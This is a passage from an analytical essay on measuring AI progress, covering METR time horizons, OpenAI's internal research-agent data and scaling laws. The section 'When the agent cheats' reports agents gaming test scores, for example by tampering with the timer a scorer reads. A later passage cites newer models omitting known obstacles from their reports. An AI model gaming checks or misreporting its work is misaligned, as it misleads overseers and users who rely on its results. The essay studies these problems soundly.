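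Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model fails, as well as tasks it completes, to locate the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence to rule out a much longer horizon. METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

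Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's measured horizon is too high, but the doubling time is about the same. This is a good defence of the long trend, because Opus 4.6's uncertainty interval spans almost four doublings, while more than 14 separate its 12-hour horizon from GPT-2's two seconds.

The defence is weaker for the last year or so. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take minutes, and Opus 4.6's on a few of the longest ones, so an unlucky choice of long tasks would move the newest points but not the old ones. When METR changed its task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Most of the new estimates were still within the old confidence intervals, but a doubling time that changes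 by a fifth with the choice of tasks can't reveal a modest acceleration. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR needed harder tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published results on a new suite, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks.

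*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the technology news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

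The new figures fit the old ones fairly well. Going from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.3 doublings, or just under five months at the new pace, and Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview. But the 16-hour and 40-hour figures are both rough, and they come from different sets of tasks.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in spring 2027. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, objects to such projections by pointing out that a baby who doubles in weight in four months won't keep doing so until college. AI could likewise run short of chips or energy, or reach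 problems that its current methods don't suit. The doubling will surely stop, but his argument doesn't show when. He was writing about Mythos Preview, and if the November figures are right, the horizon has more than doubled since.

### Whose hours?

A time horizon of a work week is only as reliable as the evidence that the tasks take people a week. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated 29% of the human times across all 228 tasks.

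METR acknowledges the shortage, which will be hard to fix. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. It would also have to find experienced programmers who could leave their jobs for a month. Measuring reliably how long a task takes people requires several successful attempts, and some people will fail. As horizons grow, they are likely to depend more on estimates.

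Witkin thinks even the measured times are worth little. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he calculates that each task had only around three successful attempts, many of them by the same people. METR also paid the testers by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

Witkin also describes two bonuses that partly offset the incentive to work slowly. On a task that takes people four hours on average, a tester paid $50 an hour would earn a $100 bonus for succeeding and another $200 for being the fastest. Working two hours longer than necessary would earn an extra $100 but might lose the $200 bonus. A tester with no hope of being the fastest would still gain by working slowly, so the objection has some force.

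Errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons more than the doubling time. If people took twice as long as they needed on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this kind of error by reanalysing METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, would make them 28% to 47% longer.

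Errors that grow with task length are more worrying because they would distort the measured growth rate. If people dawdled more on long tasks, METR would overestimate the growth. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, their quick times would make recent models' horizons look too short, and METR would underestimate the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this second bias and has asked METR for the data.

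Another experiment by Kwa and colleagues gives a better reason than Witkin's to be careful with the word "hours". It compared METR's regular maintainers with outside contractors on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. Like the contractors, METR's testers are mostly skilled but new to the problem. At the same ratio, a 16-hour task on METR's scale might take somebody who already knows the code between one and three hours. An employer estimating how much of an experienced employee's week an agent could take over should therefore expect much less than the headline number.

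### Tidy tasks

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists several ways they often differ from real projects. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, it rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and one mistake seldom ruins the attempt. The environment mostly doesn't change until the agent acts.

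Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 such kinds of "messiness". No model they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. It shows how far the models of early 2025 were from doing ordinary professional work. It is weaker as a criticism of the trend, because models improved at a similar pace on both halves and showed no sign of levelling off on the messier one. But a program could score even the messier tasks, so the comparison can't show what happens when people disagree about whether the work is any good.

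Models may also have seen the answers during training, and a model that remembers a solution will look more capable than it is. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of tasks that METR took from HCAST, its main collection. Eleven of these had publicly available solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. METR's experiment with its own software changes offers some reassurance, though it was small. Those changes were not public, and the agents still did about as well as the contractors' times suggested.

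METR also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in large open-source software projects. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on these problems, compared with about every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR suspects the difference is partly because the people who labelled the benchmark underestimated how long its easier problems would take a newcomer. These more realistic tasks didn't slow the trend, but as with METR's own tasks, a computer can check the answers.

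Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones people care about. Tasks that take weeks usually depend on other people, and the goals often change along the way. Companies already struggle to judge their own employees' work on such projects. The gap is visible in AI companies' own data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for agents in October on research tasks of only two to four hours. METR also found in its November update that models fell short of people on tasks that call for judgement.

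### Half the time, and only on software

Marcus's simpler objection is that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He sees unreliability as the central problem with generative AI, and a chart of 50% horizons doesn't measure reliable performance. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter, but nobody has good data at 95% or 99%.

The reason is partly statistical. Suppose METR had 20 independent tasks of about the same length. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would complete all 20 tasks 36% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 99% would do so 82% of the time. METR therefore couldn't tell from a perfect score which of the two rates an agent had. A few faulty tasks or scoring programs would also hide the difference. The 50% point is much easier to estimate, so it is a sensible choice for tracking progress, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent is reliable enough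 to work unsupervised on something like a customer database.

The 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% ones, doubling every 204 days in the 2025 paper. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview. That is a quarter of its 50% horizon and not far below the five hours that a constant failure rate would predict. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes a few months earlier. The two 80% figures come from different task suites and both are noisy, so the real improvement may be smaller, but reliability does seem to have improved as the 50% horizon rose.

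Whether a 50% chance of success is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer who can check the result in a minute may find an agent useful even if it succeeds only half the time on a day's work. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Retrying helps much less in practice, because repeated runs on the same task in METR's data mostly all succeed or all fail. A 50% success rate would be too low for a bank's payroll software, but an agent that could break into half the systems it attacked would be alarming.

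Marcus also stresses that the chart covers only software. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an earlier article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praised the care that went into METR's problems but rejected measuring their difficulty by human time. Ord similarly points out that AI fails at some simple spatial puzzles but quickly does some jobs that would take people extremely long. Human time works reasonably well as a measure within METR's suite, where it accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. It may not work for a collection that mixes programming with watching films and assembling furniture, and METR reports that horizons can differ by a large factor between domains.

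So a work-week horizon on software tasks is not evidence of a work-week horizon in law or management. Marcus suspects that recent gains depend heavily on formal checking and on tools such as code interpreters, which suit programming and mathematics especially well. This is plausible, but it matters more for predicting progress in other fields than for judging what software agents can do now, since an agent that finishes a task because its harness lets it run tests has still finished it.

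### When the agent cheats

Agents can game the score on a test, as they can in training. For example, an agent told to speed up a program might tamper with the clock that the scoring program reads. METR changed or removed some tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 because they were too easy to game, but a capable agent can find tricks that the designers missed, and METR then has to decide how to count the runs that used them.

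Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks. It completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR excludes the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the agent's success rate falls as gradually with task length as Opus 4.5's does, a rise from 40% to 80% at a given length makes its time horizon about 21 times as long.

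This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose results METR published in June 2026. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would take well over a year to grow that much. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

None of the three ways of counting gives the model's true ability. Counting cheating as failure understates its ability if the agent could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard. The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful for someone who checks the work carefully enough to reject a cheat.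 Someone who relies on an automatic score would see results closer to 270 hours, and might not discover the cheating until the software failed.

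## Research tasks handed to agents inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. The everyday work people give agents often has neither, and the third step in the argument is that agents succeed at it anyway. The most detailed public evidence is OpenAI's data on how often agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. OpenAI published the first figures on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, and a longer report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November.

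In the November report, OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working on their own completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. This is fast progress, but the rates are lower than METR's results would suggest. Recent models have a 50% time horizon of a work week on METR's new suite, so they ought to complete far more than half of three-hour tasks.

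### How OpenAI judges a task

These tasks are jobs that researchers gave to coding agents during their normal work, not tests. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects. For the September report, OpenAI decided whether each task had succeeded using what it calls an agentic classifier, presumably an AI agent that searches the records for evidence of what happened. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need to do them, and dropped those whose outcome was uncertain. Its graph also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

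Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its methodology for November, so the September description is only a rough guide to the newer rates. The March and October rates both come from the November report, which makes them safer to compare with each other than with anything published in September.

The lengths of the OpenAI tasks are all estimates, because no person did the tasks separately for comparison. The September report gives the time "a human" would take, which could mean the researcher who made the request or a competent person new to the project. An estimate made after the session may also depend on how the session went. If a task looks longer because the agent struggled with it, more failures will be counted among the long tasks, and agents will look worse at long tasks than they are.

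Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a great deal. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 60 have a clear outcome, and 46% of those 60 succeed. The true success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the other 40. Tasks with unclear outcomes are probably hard to check, such as deciding what a puzzling experiment means, so the published rates may still be weighted towards work that suits agents.

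### Which research tasks agents complete

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI gives three examples in its introduction, and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two more from the November report.

| Kind of work | Tasks completed by agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
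| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

A training run can last for weeks, and someone has to monitor it for problems. Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users. For broader categories of tasks, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

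Agents do worst at writing serving code, which is slightly surprising because programming is where they do best on benchmarks. One likely reason is that serving code has to be very fast and fit into a large system full of unwritten conventions, while monitoring mostly means comparing a stream of numbers with their expected values.

The low success rates matter more than the high ones for a whole project. With the rates in the table and independent failures, an agent that had to launch a run, monitor it and then write the serving code would succeed at all three about 7% of the time. In practice, a person steps in when the agent fails. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks, along with computing power.

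### Why the rates could be too high or too low

Researchers can choose not to give an agent a task they expect it to botch. The 46% rate therefore covers only tasks that somebody thought worth delegating, and the rate for everything researchers do is probably lower.

The mix of tasks they delegate also changes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may explain part of the rise. Agents that always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks in serving code would succeed 30% of the time overall if a tenth of their work were monitoring and the rest were serving code. If half were monitoring, they would succeed 52% of the time without having improved at either kind of task. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI reported in September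 that agent use had grown across all kinds of research work since January, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table.

Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI's researchers increasingly give agents higher-level tasks, and a four-hour task that involves designing an experiment is harder than four hours of routine repairs. They can also try tasks that an agent is unlikely to complete. By mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers had run at least four agents at once, so a failed attempt may take little of their attention. A vague or impossible request will fail however good the agent is.

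The success rates also understate how useful the agents are, because agents have to succeed on their own. An agent that needs one sentence of correction to finish six hours of work still saves its user most of a day. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

TechRadar reports that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and a classifier judging the work may miss some of them. The agents' own reports may not help it catch them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A classifier that relied on such reports would count too many successes.

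OpenAI is also measuring its own progress against targets it has announced publicly, and outsiders can't check the underlying sessions. But a company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to publicize a 25% success rate. The rise since March is probably mostly real, because results on both groups of tasks improved by more than 20 percentage points in seven months and the same companies' models also improved on independent tests. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from better agents rather than better-chosen tasks.

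### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Naam, who earlier criticised METR's charts, thinks these data show that benchmark horizons badly mislead people about real work. In the data Google published with Gemini 4 Argon, he finds an 80% horizon of around nine minutes. For OpenAI he gets 16 minutes, after adjusting the figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and errors in the agents' tools.

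He compares these with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. On METR's older tasks, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Extending that relationship to the newest models gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and roughly six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. According to Naam, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

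A rough check supports Naam's figure of 16 minutes. If OpenAI's two October rates are placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their groups, a METR-type curve through them gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, since Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't, but his order of magnitude is clearly right.

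An 80% horizon measured on real work is sensitive to impossible requests, though. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. On the same rough curve, excluding impossible requests would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 if they made up a tenth of all requests, and to 44 if they made up a fifth. Even 44 minutes is only about a twelfth of nine hours, so Naam seems right that no reasonable allowance for bad requests closes the gap.

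Differences in whose time was estimated could explain much more of the gap. Naam accepts that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, and dividing his ratios by ten reduces them to about 3 and 4. In METR's experiment on its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Adjusting by that range instead leaves the benchmark horizons about 2 to 8 times too long. Either correction is fair only if OpenAI and Google estimated how long their own experts would take. If they estimated how long a capable newcomer would take, most of Naam's gap remains.

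The gap is also smaller at 50% success. A 40-hour work week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's rates, so the slowest contractors in METR's experiment would account for the whole gap. Any remaining gap probably comes from what METR's tasks leave out. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing.

Naam's other claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. The rough curves agree with him about 80% but not about 50%:

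| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, agents at OpenAI have improved at a pace between METR's old doubling time of seven months and its new one of 3.6 months. The 80% row is less certain than the 50% row because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. It also fits the idea that some failures, such as those caused by unclear requests or broken tools, have little to do with the length of the task. If so, better models would improve a lot on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

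How much this 33-fold gap matters depends on which row's trend continues. Closing it would take about five doublings. If the horizon for real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's extrapolated figure in a year and a half. If it doubled every 19 months, that would take eight years. Naam's comparison is good evidence that METR's hours shouldn't be read as hours of an expert's job, but it is much weaker evidence about how long the gap will last.

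Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. In its safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Google also has a stake in the answer, since a finding of strong acceleration would probably commit it to stricter precautions. But low success rates on real tasks are what one would expect if Google is right.

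### The research intern and the ideas behind Astra

OpenAI announced in September, based on its own measurements, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the deadline for this goal and for a second one, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

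Agents that "can" do three-day tasks probably still fail most of them without help. If agents complete 35% of the tasks that take up to a day, they presumably complete a smaller share of those that take three. Extrapolating from the rough October curve gives 17%, which leaves out tasks that agents finish with some help. That success rate would be too low for a human intern, but agents cost less to run in parallel.

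In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it produces anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly says that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

For now, people still choose what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced in the September data. For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September, credited every central idea to people. Models had helped to implement those ideas, which is compatible with OpenAI's claim at the launch, reported in InfoCity's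 *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that earlier models had played a substantial role in training Astra.

The answers were different for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the November report. Pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said that the main idea was human but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

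These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea that emerges from a long conversation is hard to divide. Researchers may also be inclined to credit themselves with the best ideas. But the change between the two models is in the direction one would expect if agents were starting to contribute to the ideas, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes something similar. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports him as writing that AI had meaningful input into the design of the latest models, while faster progress in pretraining during 2026 came mainly from long-term research and investment in computing power.

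OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than agents at judging which ideas deserve attention. Some complain that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

### Feeling faster and being faster

OpenAI's staff value their agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time per day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. When OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

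People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

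That trial tested models that are now very old, on people working in code they knew intimately, where an assistant has least to offer. It does not show that AI slows programmers down today. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that data from a follow-up study suggest newer models speed developers up materially. But the first trial's finding that developers misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by nearly 40 percentage points still stands, and OpenAI's polls have no safeguard against a similar error.

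Some of OpenAI's evidence depends less on impressions. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the company's main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since January 2025, though the computing power available for experiments grew a great deal over the same period. These changes are better evidence that people work differently than that they make discoveries faster.

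A new randomised trial would be the obvious way to settle this, but METR now considers its old design unreliable. Some developers declined to join the follow-up, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The study therefore lost many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than the raw data suggest. OpenAI's success rates are biased the other way because they include only tasks that people chose to give to agents.

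Developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work. Suppose a job takes a developer two hours by hand and an agent three. Timed individually, each job takes 50% longer with AI. But a developer who starts four agents together can finish four jobs in about three hours instead of eight, provided that all four succeed and checking them takes little time.

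## Scaling: what more computing power has bought, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra

The fourth step in the argument is that AI keeps improving as developers put in more computing power, or compute for short. Much of the confidence in this step comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts text. These formulas have a good record, but they don't directly predict how well a model will do a job, and they leave out changes that produced some of the largest gains since 2024.

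### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law is already history. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a short formula to the results:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). *N* is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always know how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited training text. The remaining letters are constants the researchers estimated from their data.

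A training run takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a bigger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a developer should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Most developers at the time were building ever larger models but training them all on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by using the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. It was also over four times as large as any model used to derive the finding, so the comparison tested whether the finding held for larger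 models.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that if the developer divides the compute in the best way, the reducible loss (the part above *E*) is proportional to compute raised to the power −*αβ*/(*α* + *β*). With the original exponents, 0.3392 for *α* and 0.2849 for *β*, that power is about −0.155. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30% (10^−0.155 ≈ 0.70). The next 30% cut takes another tenfold increase, and halving the reducible loss takes nearly 90 times the compute.

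At Chinchilla's budget, the formula gives a loss of 1.92, of which 1.69 is *E*. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.85. A model with a loss of 1.92 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among 6.8 equally likely options. At 1.85, there would be 6.4 options. We can't tell from this small improvement what the larger model could do that the smaller one couldn't.

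The original fit contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They fitted the formula again and got 0.366 for *β* instead of 0.285. One of the original researchers confirmed that their software had stopped before it found the best fit. The published margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. With the corrected exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute.

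The correction did not change the practical advice. The original formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself used 20, and the corrected formula also gives about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more precise method and again found that parameters and text should grow together.

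### From loss to ability

The formula predicts a model's loss, but the loss doesn't show which tasks the model can do. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, both scored 81.8%.

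Researchers know about this gap. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) warns that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses two ways abilities depart from the smooth curve: emergent abilities, which seem to appear abruptly as models grow, and inverse scaling, where larger models do worse.

The law predicts even less about control. The Chinchilla experiments came closest to testing behaviour when they measured how toxic the models' unprompted text was, and Chinchilla and Gopher differed negligibly. This isn't surprising, because a better text predictor is better at predicting both polite and abusive text. It would presumably also be better at predicting both obedient and disobedient agents. Whether it behaves obediently in use depends on its later training and its instructions, so a falling loss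 is no evidence either way about whether it will take unauthorised actions.

### One score from many benchmarks

Loss doesn't measure ability, so researchers need another way to track progress. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because on a test hard enough for this year's models, last year's score near zero and next year's score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

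The index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose a gain of ten points on the index takes a model from 20% to 50% on a benchmark. Another ten points should take it to 80%, and ten more to 94%. Equal gains on the index multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor, even as the percentages level off near 100%. The index can therefore keep rising after models come close to perfect scores on many of its benchmarks, as long as harder ones replace them.

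The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales every other score to match. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, states that the calculation uses no information about dates or compute, so a steady rise over time isn't built into the scores.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The best models without such training gained only 6 points a year. In a slightly different analysis, Epoch AI put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points afterwards. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 16 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. So 14 to 16 points a year is a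 fair summary, although scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have recently risen faster.

Astra's performance on the index was uneven across subjects. It set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software version. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models, including the top two on the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. This fits the low success rates on real research tasks at OpenAI. The index is good evidence that models keep improving on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about their other abilities.

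### Less training, higher score

A model's capability depends on more than training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the ECI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

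OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's from a likely cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a training time of 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two high figures gives a total almost five times that of the two low ones. It is therefore much more certain which model used more compute than how many times more it used.

GPT-4.5 was roughly as good as its size predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, estimates how much extra pretraining improves a model by comparing eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months and that differ mainly in scale. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and did at least as well as that estimate implied. Its reception was still lukewarm, which many people took as a sign that scaling had stopped working. In Transformer's *Where have the really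 big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, says he believes OpenAI saw the model as a disaster because a smaller Anthropic model was better at coding.

By then, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Before late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then began to produce reasoning models, and Epoch estimates that the new methods matched the old performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further now costs $20 million to pretrain, with the cost of further training unchanged. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

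The ECI scores contain a few comparisons that help to isolate the effect.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 | Fixed |

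DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's pretrained model to reason, and the score rose by almost 7 points in under a month. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one for reasoning and one for direct answers, and their scores differ by about 6 points. Because pretraining was roughly the same within each pair, differences of that size are strong evidence that the later training and the longer answers matter.

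These scores also provide a rough check on Epoch's tenfold estimate. GPT-4.5 scored about 11 points more than GPT-4, with ten times the pretraining compute and two years of other improvements, so ten times the compute adds at most about 11 points by itself. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed at least 12 times GPT-4.5's compute to match GPT-5 by pretraining alone. The scores' margins of error are wide enough that this multiple could be as low as 4 or in the hundreds, so the agreement with Epoch's estimate is partly luck.

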